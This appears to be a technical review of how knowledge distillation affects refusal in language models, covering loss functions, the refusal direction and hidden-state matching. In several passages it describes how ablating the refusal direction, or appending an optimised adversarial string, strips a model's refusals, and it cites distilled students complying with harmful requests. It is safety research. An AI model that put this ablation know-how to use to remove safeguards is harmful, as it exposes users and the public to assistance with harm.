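# Distillation losses that match a teacher model's internal refusal mechanism

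## Distillation, refusal and where refusal sits in a model

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually the smaller of the two. Developers distill language models because small models are cheap to run and a student often keeps much of its teacher's skill. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing scam, but a student may not keep its teacher's refusals. Distillation can improve a student's answers in general while weakening its tendency to refuse.

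One proposed remedy is to add a representation-matching loss, a training term that penalises differences between the student's and teacher's internal states, and to apply it where the teacher's refusals arise. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that distils a large model into a small one using a loss aimed at the teacher's "refusal direction" (explained below). Most of the evidence comes instead from fine-tuning, pruning and pairs of models of the same size.

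### The standard distillation loss

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) proposed training the small network on the large one's whole list of probabilities, the "soft targets", along with the correct answers. For language models the usual loss is a weighted sum:

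L = (1 − α) · CE + α · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the teacher's distribution over the next token, q is the student's, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. CE, the cross-entropy, is −log q(y), where y is the token that comes next in the training text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions agree. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that KL in this form penalises a student that gives low probability to any token the teacher rates as likely. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues set α to 0.5 and distilled three pairs of open models, including Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) gives the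 same formula for models with compatible vocabularies.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "I" (which opens "I cannot help with that") and "Sure", and the prompt is harmful. The teacher gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. The student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the training text continues with "I". Then CE is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511, KL is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226, and with α = 0.5 the loss is about 0.369. Training lowers the loss by moving probability towards "I". CE alone would push that probability to 1, and KL alone would stop it at 0.9. The combined loss is smallest at 0.95, where it is about 0.036.

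Practitioners often soften both distributions first by dividing the models' raw scores by a temperature τ greater than 1. At τ = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely token counts for more in the comparison. Softening also shrinks the gradients by a factor of τ², so *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* recommends multiplying them by τ² to compensate.

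Someone who distils from a commercial API often sees only the teacher's text. Each soft target then collapses to the single token the teacher produced, and the loss reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Output-only distillation covers training on either soft targets or text alone, since neither loss includes a term for the models' internal computation.

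The loss depends on the student only through q, so two students that both assign a probability of 0.95 to "I" get the same loss, however they computed it. The loss is also measured only on the training texts. Budathoki and colleagues distilled on databricks-dolly-15k, a set of ordinary instructions, and the teacher has little or no reason to refuse instructions of that kind.

### Measuring refusal

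The usual safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. A lower ASR is safer, but a model could reach zero by refusing everything, so careful evaluations also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes the example "How to kill the lights in my room?", a harmless question that a model might refuse because of the word "kill".

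*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) is fairly typical of current practice. It uses 420 harmful prompts, 350 benign ones as a control, and a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge the answers. The older practice was to search the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Phrase matching undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models, and the size of the undercount depends on each model's style. Using it to compare a teacher and student could therefore make a change of wording look like a loss of safety.

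### Hidden states, layers and attention heads

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token of text, called the hidden state. In Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, this vector has 4,096 entries. Transformers update the hidden state in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3 8B and 80 in Llama-3 70B. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network (the MLP), which works on each token's vector alone. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

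An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, called its attention pattern. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current hidden state. Researchers can therefore examine which tokens a head draws on separately from what it adds.

Chat models wrap the user's instruction in a fixed template that ends with a few marker tokens. The model processes these post-instruction tokens just before it starts its answer, so they are a natural place to look for what determines whether the model refuses.

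### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the hidden state at every layer l and every post-instruction position i, and subtracted one average from the other:

r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

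where μ is the mean over harmful prompts and ν the mean over harmless ones. The length of r measures how far apart the two averages lie. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector r̂, the refusal direction, and the product r̂ · x, the projection, measures how far any hidden state x lies along it. In two dimensions, if harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (0, −3), then r = (3, 4), its length is 5 and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average projects to 2.6 and the harmless one to −2.4. The difference between them, 5, is the projection gap.

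This procedure yields a candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless prompts. As a proxy for refusal, they measured the log-odds that the answer opens with a token typical of refusals, such as "I". They kept the candidate whose removal lowered these log-odds most on harmful prompts, subject to some conditions. Adding the vector had to bring the average log-odds on harmless prompts above zero, and removing it had to leave the output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged (a KL divergence below 0.1). The vector also had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers, because one taken close to the output might only block the word "I".

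The chosen layer and token position vary a good deal between models. Counting from zero, the layer is 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, 25 of 80 in Llama-3 70B and 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Anyone who wants a student to match its teacher at the refusal layer therefore first has to decide which layers in the two models correspond.

A difference between averages could be a by-product with no influence on the answer, so the researchers intervened on it. Directional ablation removes the component along r̂ from every hidden state, at all layers and positions:

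x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

In the toy example, the state (2, 1) projects to 2; ablation changes it to (0.8, −0.6), which projects to 0. Across the 13 models, ablation sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. The two were scored separately because an answer can contain a stock refusal phrase and still be harmful. An ablated Qwen 72B, for example, opened one answer with a refusal and then outlined how to break into a laboratory's systems. Activation addition tests the reverse by adding r to the hidden states at the layer r was taken from while the model processes a harmless prompt. With r added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

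Ablation lowered the models' scores on general benchmarks by less than one per cent on average, apart from a consistent drop on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model can evidently lose its refusals and keep its skills, which is what people fear from distillation. But ablation does not always remove refusals so effectively. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9 per cent with no system prompt but only 22.6 per cent with its default one, which contains explicit safety instructions.

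Later experiments broadly support the causal claim. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the refusal direction in the newer OLMo-3 7B. Refusal dropped from 0.25 to zero, while the model's moral judgments hardly changed. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech. Ablating the direction at layer 16 initially moved a score for leaning towards refusal by 7.10, while ablating random directions as a control moved it by at most 0.02. Later work has raised doubts about whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal.

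Arditi and colleagues also traced which components write to the refusal direction, r̂. In Qwen 1.8B, they projected each head's output onto r̂ and selected the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. At the last token, these heads normally attend to the instruction. When the researchers appended a near-gibberish string optimised to defeat refusal, the heads' attention shifted to the string and their contribution along r̂ fell steeply. The researchers tested one small model and one string, and they chose the number eight, so the result identifies strong contributors but doesn't show that they are sufficient. Other researchers have since identified refusal heads by other measures.

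### What "preserving the mechanism" can mean

Saying that a student has preserved its teacher's refusal mechanism can mean three things. The first is about behaviour: the student refuses the same requests as the teacher. The second is about separation: the student's hidden states separate harmful from harmless prompts as the teacher's do, for instance with a similar projection gap. The third is about cause: this separation produces the student's refusals, so ablating it would stop them.

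A student trained with an output-only loss can match its teacher's behaviour without matching how the teacher separates harmful prompts from benign ones or what causes it to refuse, because the loss rewards only matching outputs. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers, on continuing number sequences. The student kept the broad ability, but it had no counterpart to one of the teacher's heads that tracks earlier members of the sequence, and it relied more heavily on fewer components. Continuing number sequences is very different from refusal, but *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a more relevant experiment, which fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and benign instructions and varied the target answers for the harmful ones. Training on a fixed refusal produced a near-perfect fit within roughly 100 steps,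 and so did training on a fixed sentence unrelated to refusal. If a model can learn to answer harmful prompts with an arbitrary sentence as easily as with an apology, a student that apologises may have learned little more than to output a fixed string in response to a trigger. Its hidden states must still separate harmful prompts from benign ones somehow, or it would apologise in response to every prompt, but they need not do so in the same way as the teacher's.

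A model can also represent harm internally without reliably refusing harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. A simple classifier reading their late layers could still separate harmful from benign requests with an AUC above 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the distinction no longer reliably led to refusal. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In the three chat models they studied, hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the template group mainly by whether the model will refuse. Harmful requests that a model accepted sat with the harmful group at the earlier position and with the accepted group at the later one. Harmless prompts that a model refused showed the opposite pattern.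 A loss that matched hidden states only at the end of the instruction could therefore transfer the recognition of harm without the refusal.

Base models, which have had no chat training and do not refuse, also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones to some degree. Arditi and colleagues found that a base model's internal states on harmful prompts align with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, and concluded that safety training repurposes an existing feature. Reblitz-Richardson found a much weaker link in OLMo-3, where directions extracted from the base and chat models had a cosine of only 0.155. Identical directions would give 1, and a matched chance comparison gave about 0.07. The two findings may both be right, because the first method projects base-model states onto the chat model's direction and the second compares two directions.

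A linear classifier can also separate hidden states perfectly when the labels are random. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained one on the hidden states of 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy. It still reached 100 per cent at nearly all layers after he shuffled the labels, because 48 points in 4,096 dimensions can be split in any way. On prompts held out of training, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent with the shuffled labels and was between 73 and 100 per cent with the true ones. Showing separation therefore requires held-out prompts, and showing cause requires an intervention such as ablation.

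### Why anyone would want the mechanism

The argument for matching a teacher's internals as well as its outputs starts from a criticism made in *Circuit Distillation* (2025), that a student trained only on outputs has to work out for itself how to do the task. Sample refusals cover a tiny part of what users will ask. A student that has learned to refuse requests resembling the samples might comply when the same request is disguised or written in another language, where the teacher would still refuse. If the student had the teacher's mechanism, the argument goes, it would refuse about the same range of requests as the teacher.

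This is a hypothesis, and there is little evidence on it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) is consistent with it. Training student models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini was meant to make them safer, but it made them less safe. However, the paper suggests a different explanation, that distillation magnified small flaws in o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1 per cent of the time. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* offers some evidence against the hypothesis, because its fixed refusals carried over to harmful prompts that the models had not trained on. But those prompts came from the same data, and the paper suggests that refusals learned this way may be easy to overwrite.

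There is also an argument against copying the teacher's refusal mechanism. Arditi and colleagues could remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing because so much of it depended on one direction. Refusal would presumably be just as cheap to remove from a student that faithfully reproduced this dependence.

A fair test would compare the attack success rates of two students on requests unlike any in the training data. Both students would refuse familiar harmful prompts equally often, but only one would have been trained with a matching loss. The test would also have to measure over-refusal, since a student that refused more of everything would otherwise pass.

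## What output-only distillation does to refusal

Distillation on harmless instructions can weaken a small chat model's refusals, even though the data never shows it complying with a harmful request. Budathoki and colleagues distilled three students that already refused harmful requests, and in most runs the student complied with more of them than before.

### Distilling on harmless instructions

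The teacher-student pairs were Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B with Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-3B, all in their chat-trained versions. Each student trained on 11,435 Dolly instructions, going through them eight times. The training used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

The experiments mainly varied the format of the training prompts. One condition used the model's own chat template, and the other used plain text with headings such as "Instruction" and "Response". The main tests used the chat template for every student, because that is how people use a deployed chat model.

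The two safety tests that matter most here are SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and HarmBench, which in this study has 320 harmful behaviours with five prompts for each. The researchers measured usefulness by ROUGE-L, averaged over four sets of instructions. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer. The last two columns of the table describe the refusal direction.

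| Student | SORRY-Bench ASR (%) | HarmBench ASR (%) | ROUGE-L | Cosine with original direction | Projection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before | 16.04 | 11.56 | 22.35 | – | 368.78 |
| Gemma, chat template | 51.36 | 19.56 | 30.18 | 0.53 | 175.60 |
| Gemma, plain text | 19.18 | 14.25 | 23.63 | 0.99 | 355.76 |
| Llama, before | 26.72 | 12.18 | 19.84 | – | 20.38 |
| Llama, chat template | 30.86 | 39.75 | 29.03 | 0.75 | 18.48 |
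| Llama, plain text | 27.36 | 29.81 | 24.75 | 0.97 | 20.87 |
| Qwen, before | 36.29 | 17.69 | 22.46 | – | 118.45 |
| Qwen, chat template | 40.99 | 30.81 | 28.95 | 0.54 | 83.21 |
| Qwen, plain text | 34.93 | 17.81 | 23.96 | 0.99 | 110.69 |

Training in the chat template raised Gemma's compliance with SORRY-Bench requests from about one in six to half, while training in plain text barely changed it. For Llama and Qwen, refusal fell more on HarmBench than on SORRY-Bench, so running only one of the two benchmarks would have missed much of the loss in at least one model family.

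Much of this damage has little to do with the teacher. Fine-tuning the same students on Dolly alone, in the chat template and with no teacher, raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR to 53.18 and Qwen's to 41.67, slightly above the figures for distillation. Llama's HarmBench ASR, by contrast, was lower without a teacher (22.50) than with one (39.75).

The teachers may also have lost some of their own refusals before distillation began. Budathoki and colleagues describe them in an appendix as fine-tuned, which fits the Gemma teacher's average ROUGE-L of 31.51, compared with 22.91 for Gemma-2-9B before any fine-tuning. In a separate check, fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B in the chat template raised its SORRY-Bench ASR from 12.05 to 46.36. If the teacher was fine-tuned the same way, the student's ASR of 51.36 may reflect fairly faithful copying of the teacher's behavior. The paper reports the distillation teacher's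 SORRY-Bench ASR only for Qwen, where the teacher scored 38.75 and the student rose from 36.29 to 40.99. The study therefore compares each student with the same model before distillation, and can't measure how much of a safe teacher's refusal failed to reach the student.

Another experiment varied the teacher's and student's templates separately. Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR reached 51.36 when both used the chat template, but stayed close to its starting value when only the teacher (16.90) or only the student (18.33) used it. The researchers conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the increase, but in these figures the chat template does little harm unless both models use it. The 18.33 is more surprising, because that student trained on Dolly's answers in the chat template, which had led to an ASR of 53.18 without a teacher. The soft targets from a teacher prompted in plain text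 apparently preserved the student's refusals. However, the researchers give no ROUGE-L for the mixed runs, so this student may simply have learned less.

The choice of output loss also affects refusal. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions in the KL term, so it penalises a student that gives probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. With reverse KL and the chat template, Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR was 41.29 instead of 51.36, and its ROUGE-L was slightly higher at 30.63. Adding the two forms of KL together lowered the ASR to 38.11. Both ASRs are still more than twice the original student's.

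### Whether plain text is a fix

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in plain text and deploying with the chat template when safety is the priority, though they caution that nobody has tested how robust this is. Their own results also give reason for doubt, because the plain-text students gained little from training. Gemma's ROUGE-L rose by 1.28 points, against 7.83 with the chat template, so it kept its refusals along with most of its other behavior.

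The other reason appears when the harmful requests themselves come in plain text. On SORRY-Bench in that format, the original Gemma student had an ASR of 19.92 and the one distilled in plain text had 40.99. Qwen went from 44.92 to 57.65, which was worse than the 54.09 of the student distilled in the chat template. Plain-text training seems to have confined much of the damage to the format in which it took place, and the main tests didn't use that format. (The chat-template students also got worse in plain text, and in Gemma's case much worse, at 71.51.)

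Mixing the formats didn't help much. With half the examples in each format, Gemma got nearly the whole gain in ROUGE-L (29.60) and about two thirds of the rise in attack success rate.

ROUGE-L is also a weak measure of capability, because a student can raise its score by answering in a style closer to the reference answers. On Vicuna, one of the four instruction sets, all three students distilled in the chat template scored lower than before. The experiment shows a tradeoff between refusals and resemblance to reference answers, but it is less clear whether the students became more capable.

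### What happened to the refusal direction

The researchers used SORRY-Bench and Dolly prompts to compute a refusal direction for each student before and after training. The table gives the cosine between the two directions. Their formula measures the projection gap along each model's own direction, so a student could keep its full gap even if its refusal direction changed.

In the Gemma student distilled in the chat template, the harmful and harmless averages are 175.60 apart along the new direction, which has a cosine of 0.53 with the original one. If both figures come from the same layer, the averages are only about 0.53 × 175.60 ≈ 93 apart along the original direction, a quarter of the original 368.78. For the plain-text student, the same calculation gives about 352, or 96 per cent of the original. A loss that held the student to its original projections would have had a large change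 to correct in the chat-template student and almost none in the plain-text student.

Within each family, the student whose refusal direction turned further from the original also complied more often. This pattern does not hold across families. Gemma's and Qwen's directions turned by almost the same amount in the chat template, yet the SORRY-Bench ASR rose by 35 points for Gemma and by 5 for Qwen. Llama's direction turned least, but Llama had the largest rise on HarmBench.

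The results for the plain-text Llama student suggest that preserving this geometry may not be enough to preserve refusal. Its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the original, and its projection gap is slightly wider than before, but its HarmBench ASR more than doubled, from 12.18 to 29.81.

It is uncertain how much this case shows, because the rise depends on the training and test setup. It disappears when the teacher uses the chat template (11.44) and when the loss is reverse KL (12.56). It also mostly disappears when the test prompts omit the start-of-text and end-of-text markers, with this student scoring 17.50 and the original 16.38. Results on SORRY-Bench, which supplied the harmful prompts for the direction, show almost no change. The rise may come from something particular to that training run and prompt format. Even so, the geometric measures did not indicate it.

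The choice of harmless prompts is also a problem, because Dolly was both the training set and the harmless half of the comparison. Eight passes through Dolly in the chat template could change how a student represents Dolly prompts in that template, which would rotate the refusal direction even if refusal itself had not changed. The students trained on plain text never saw Dolly in the chat template, which the researchers used for measurement. This difference may explain part of the contrast between 0.53 and 0.99. A separate set of harmless prompts would have shown whether it does.

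A small experiment with 40 SORRY-Bench prompts tested the effect of ablating each student's own refusal direction in the students distilled in the chat template. Ablation raised ASR from 25 to 62.5 per cent in Gemma and from 20 to 55 per cent in Qwen. The remaining refusals in these two students therefore depended on the direction in its new position, which suggests that distillation had weakened and moved the mechanism without destroying it. In Llama, ablation lowered ASR from 35 to 20 per cent, but this isn't a gain in safety, because nine of the 40 answers became repetitive or wandered off the subject, compared with one before, and the judge counted such answers as not complying.

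They also added the original student's direction to the plain-text students, and ASR fell to 5 per cent in Llama and to zero in the other two. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test included no harmless requests, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse those too. The plain-text students were also the ones that had kept their direction, so the experiment did not test the obvious repair of putting the original direction back into a student that had lost it.

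### Avoiding damage and transferring refusal

All three of these students refused harmful requests before distillation began. The goal for such a student is to learn the teacher's skills without losing its existing refusals. The student as it was before distillation is a natural standard, and a developer can keep a frozen copy of it to compare against during training. The copy has the same layers and hidden state size as the student, so their internals are easy to compare.

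A student that starts as a base model, with no chat training, has no refusals to preserve and must learn to refuse from the teacher. No earlier version of the student can serve as the standard, and the teacher's internals are harder to compare with the student's because the teacher usually has more layers and longer hidden states. A method that keeps distillation from damaging existing refusals may therefore not help a base model learn to refuse.

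In an intermediate case, the student sometimes refuses, but the developer wants it to refuse as reliably as a safer teacher does. The next two studies cover this case.

### Distilling refusals from o1-mini

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* used LoRA to fine-tune chat-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B on the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to 28,190 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The researchers tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts in ten languages, only four of which appeared in the training data. GPT-4o judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

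Output-only distillation raised Gemma's ASR from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent and Qwen's from 5.7 to 8.3, and repeat runs confirmed both increases. Llama's rose from 12.5 to 13.9, but that increase was not statistically significant, and in three further runs its ASR ended slightly below where it started. But those runs also produced more invalid answers, which reduced the share of safe answers from 77.3 per cent to about 71 or 72. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA still gave an ASR of 19.8 per cent, so LoRA doesn't explain the increase.

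The researchers attribute much of the problem to what they call boundary refusals, answers that are safe but discuss the sensitive subject at length. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment and explained why nobody could separate them from his crimes. The distilled Gemma's answer looked similar, but after an opening condemnation it listed ideas that had "resonated" with Germans, including antisemitism. It copied the form of a balanced answer without the judgment. Another language model, Gemma-3-12B, classed 33.1 per cent of o1-mini's answers as boundary refusals, 57.2 per cent as simple refusals and the rest as neither.

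They then trained the students on the simple refusals alone. ASR fell to 5.9 per cent in Llama and 4.03 per cent in Qwen, both below the original students. Gemma's was 11.96 per cent, lower than 21.6 but more than double its starting point. So imitating only a teacher's text can make a student safer, at least on this test, if the text consists of clear refusals.

It's harder to attribute the result to removing the boundary refusals. The researchers also removed the answers classed as neither, which by their definition include any in which o1-mini complied with the harmful request. If distillation magnified the teacher's own flaws, which is another of the paper's explanations, those answers would be the most likely cause. Removing both groups also left little more than half the data, and so less training. The researchers report no test of over-refusal, and a student that has seen only blunt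 refusals might refuse too much.

Both kinds of training reduced the students' reasoning ability. On GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, the students trained on all the answers lost about 5 to 8 points, with Llama falling from 70.43 to 62.62 per cent. Training on simple refusals alone fixed the safety problem in two students but did little to prevent the loss of reasoning, leaving Llama at 61.49 per cent and Qwen at 87.72, down from 92.12. The researchers interpret the losses as a sign of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites earlier learning.

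These students learned from text, but the paper also cites an anonymous conference submission in which distillation on soft targets did about 50 per cent more damage to safety. Budathoki and colleagues found a less consistent effect. Soft targets made Llama much less safe on HarmBench but made little difference to Gemma or Qwen on SORRY-Bench.

### Distilling safety reasoning

A refusal gives the student very little information about why the request was harmful. Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, adds the reasons. The teacher receives a written safety policy with each prompt and reasons about the policy before answering. The student then trains on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) applied this method to six small chat models, with seven reasoning models as teachers.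 Before training, they removed the answers that the safety classifier Llama-3-Guard labeled harmful.

Output-only distillation mostly succeeded in teaching students to refuse harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 such requests, the attack success rate against the smallest student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was 55.2 per cent before distillation and between 10.8 and 16.9 per cent afterwards, depending on which of six teachers was used. Against Qwen2.5-7B, an attacker model that rewrote its prompts for up to eight rounds succeeded 68 per cent of the time before distillation and 18 per cent after.

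A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student, however. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but for Llama-3.2-1B, which started at 24.9 per cent on StrongREJECT, the largest was the worst choice:

| Teacher (all DeepSeek-R1 distilled models) | StrongREJECT ASR (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 12.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 19.1 | 33.8 |
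| Llama 8B | 8.9 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 35.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 28.1 | 36.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.0 | 35.1 |

On all three benchmarks, the student of the 70-billion-parameter teacher complied far more often than it had before distillation. Bad examples are an unlikely cause, since the filter had removed the answers judged harmful. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude only that the gap doesn't track the teacher's size or ability. A one-billion-parameter model may be unable to follow the larger teacher's reasoning, but the other students show no such pattern. The smallest teacher caused a different problem, as Qwen2.5-14B scored 44.2 per cent on GSM8K after distillation from it, compared with 87.1 per cent after distillation from the 32-billion-parameter teacher.

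Pathmanathan and Huang then looked for the source of the remaining unsafe answers. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The students could refuse these requests but did so inconsistently. The researchers also compared the hidden state at each answer's last token in the distilled student and in the same student before distillation. The two states were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones, so a distilled student that complied was behaving much as it had before it learned to reason about safety.

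They turned this into a filter that draws eight answers and keeps the one whose hidden state is least like the original student's. At layer 12, the filter lowered the attack success rate by 28 to 35 per cent on average, depending on the benchmark. It also lowered GSM8K scores by 7.6 per cent and scores on part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 11.4 per cent. One classifier, Llama-3-Guard, both filtered the training data and judged the results, so it could have missed the same kinds of harmful answers both times.

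Among Budathoki's students, the one that stayed close to the model it started from was usually safer, whereas here that closeness went with unsafe answers. The results differ because Gemma had nothing to learn about refusing from Dolly, so every change put its refusals at risk, while the students of the reasoning models had to give up some of their old behaviour. A loss that ties a student to a reference copy of itself should help in a case like Gemma's, but for the reasoning models' students it could preserve the behaviour that the developer wants to remove.

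### Losses that task scores hide

An ordinary report on a distilled model does not show this damage. Judged by ROUGE-L alone, the Gemma student that complied with half of the requests in SORRY-Bench was a clear success. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues that evaluations of distillation generally have this problem. Researchers show that the student roughly matches the teacher on a main score, and they or their readers assume that it also matches in other ways that matter. Wang calls this the retention assumption and points out that the score does not support it.

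Wang defines the hidden loss for a capability as

Δ(T, S) = the average, over prompts x from D, of d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x))

where T is the teacher, S the student, φ some observable sign of the capability, d a measure of difference and D a set of prompts on which the capability is put under strain. For refusal, φ could be 1 when a model refuses and 0 when it doesn't, and d the absolute difference. Δ is then the share of prompts on which one model refuses and the other complies. Suppose there are 100 harmful prompts. The teacher refuses numbers 1 to 80 and the student numbers 16 to 95. Both have an ASR of 20 per cent, but they disagree on 30 prompts, so Δ is 0.3. Even a safety score can hide a change in what a model refuses, and the studies above compare overall rates.

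For students meant to refuse, Wang recommends unsafe requests close to the boundary, harmless requests that look dangerous, and jailbreaks in several languages. Wang also wants every distillation paper to include a short statement of which capabilities matter for the student's intended use, which of those the student lost, and why the loss is acceptable. Wang's paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its main evidence that distillation harms refusal is the o1-mini study, so it shouldn't count as support independent of that study.

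Wang accepts that distillation has always been lossy and asks only that researchers name the losses that matter. Wang also doesn't treat every difference as a loss, since a student may improve on its teacher by refusing fewer harmless requests. Δ doesn't distinguish such improvements from harm. In the Qwen pair, the teacher complied with 38.75 per cent of SORRY-Bench. A student that matched it perfectly would have had a Δ of zero but would still have been less safe than the model it started from.

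## Matching hidden states between models of different size

An output-only loss has no term for the refusal direction, so nothing prevented training from rotating and shrinking it in the Gemma student of Budathoki and colleagues. A hidden-state loss adds a term that compares the teacher's and student's internal states as they process the same text. Before chat models existed, Romero and colleagues used this technique on image networks in FitNets (2015), and TinyBERT (2020) used it to compress a language model, though neither paper addressed refusal.

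Matching hidden states to preserve refusal raises two difficulties. Models of different sizes have mismatched layers and widths, and refusal may make up so little of a hidden state that a student can match almost everything else, reach a low loss and still comply with harmful requests.

### How the loss works

With a hidden-state term, the training loss becomes

L = L_out + λ · mean ‖W h_S − h_T‖²

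Here L_out is an output loss such as the mixture of CE and KL, h_S is the student's hidden state at one layer for one token, and h_T is the teacher's hidden state at the paired layer for the same token. The matrix W converts the student's vector to the teacher's width, and λ is a weight. The mean runs over the training prompts, the chosen tokens and the chosen pairs of layers, and each pair usually has its own W.

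The matrix W maps the student's hidden states to the teacher's width. Gemma-2 2B and 9B, for example, have widths of 2,304 and 3,584, so W has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 8.3 million numbers. Training adjusts W and the student together while the teacher stays frozen. The developer discards W after training, so it doesn't make the student larger or slower. Two models of equal width don't need W.

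Suppose the student's state is (1, 2) and W turns it into (1, 2, 3), while the teacher's state is (1, 2, 5). The squared distance is 4. With λ = 0.1 and the output loss of 0.369 from the earlier example, the total loss is 0.769. The loss could instead use cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), which is about 0.024 here. Cosine distance ignores length, so (2, 4, 10) would match (1, 2, 5) perfectly. A student could therefore halve all its states, which would also halve its projection gap, without changing the cosine loss.

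The developer also has to choose which tokens to compare. Comparing states token by token only works if both models split text in the same way, which usually means they come from the same family. A loss over every token mostly compares states for ordinary words. A loss meant to preserve refusal should at least include the tokens at the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that states mainly reflect refusal.

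W can also lower the loss without fixing a mismatch between the models. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie 2 units apart in the teacher but only 0.2 apart in the student. W can stretch the student's gap by a factor of ten, so the loss is low even though the student's later layers, which don't use W, still receive a gap of 0.2. A low loss shows only that a linear formula can predict the teacher's states from the student's. The student may contain the information without using it to refuse. A developer could guard against this by restricting W to rotations, which can't stretch the gap. If the student already refuses, another option is to fit W before distillation and then freeze it, so that W can't change to compensate for later damage.

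### Pairing the layers

The simplest rule pairs layers at the same relative depth. Llama-3 8B's refusal direction came from layer 12 of 32, which corresponds to layer 10.5 in a 28-layer student such as Llama-3.2-3B, so the developer would pick layer 10 or 11. A smaller student can also have more layers than its teacher. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so some layers of a 3B student would have to share a layer of the 7B teacher.

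In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead learned the layer pairing from data. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which give 42 ordered pairs. Their method, MATCHA, predicts one model's hidden states from another's. It learns how much each source layer should contribute to each target layer, mixes the source layers in those proportions, and converts the mixture to the target's width with a small network that all layers share. They trained it on about 1,000 general instructions, using only the last token of each prompt.

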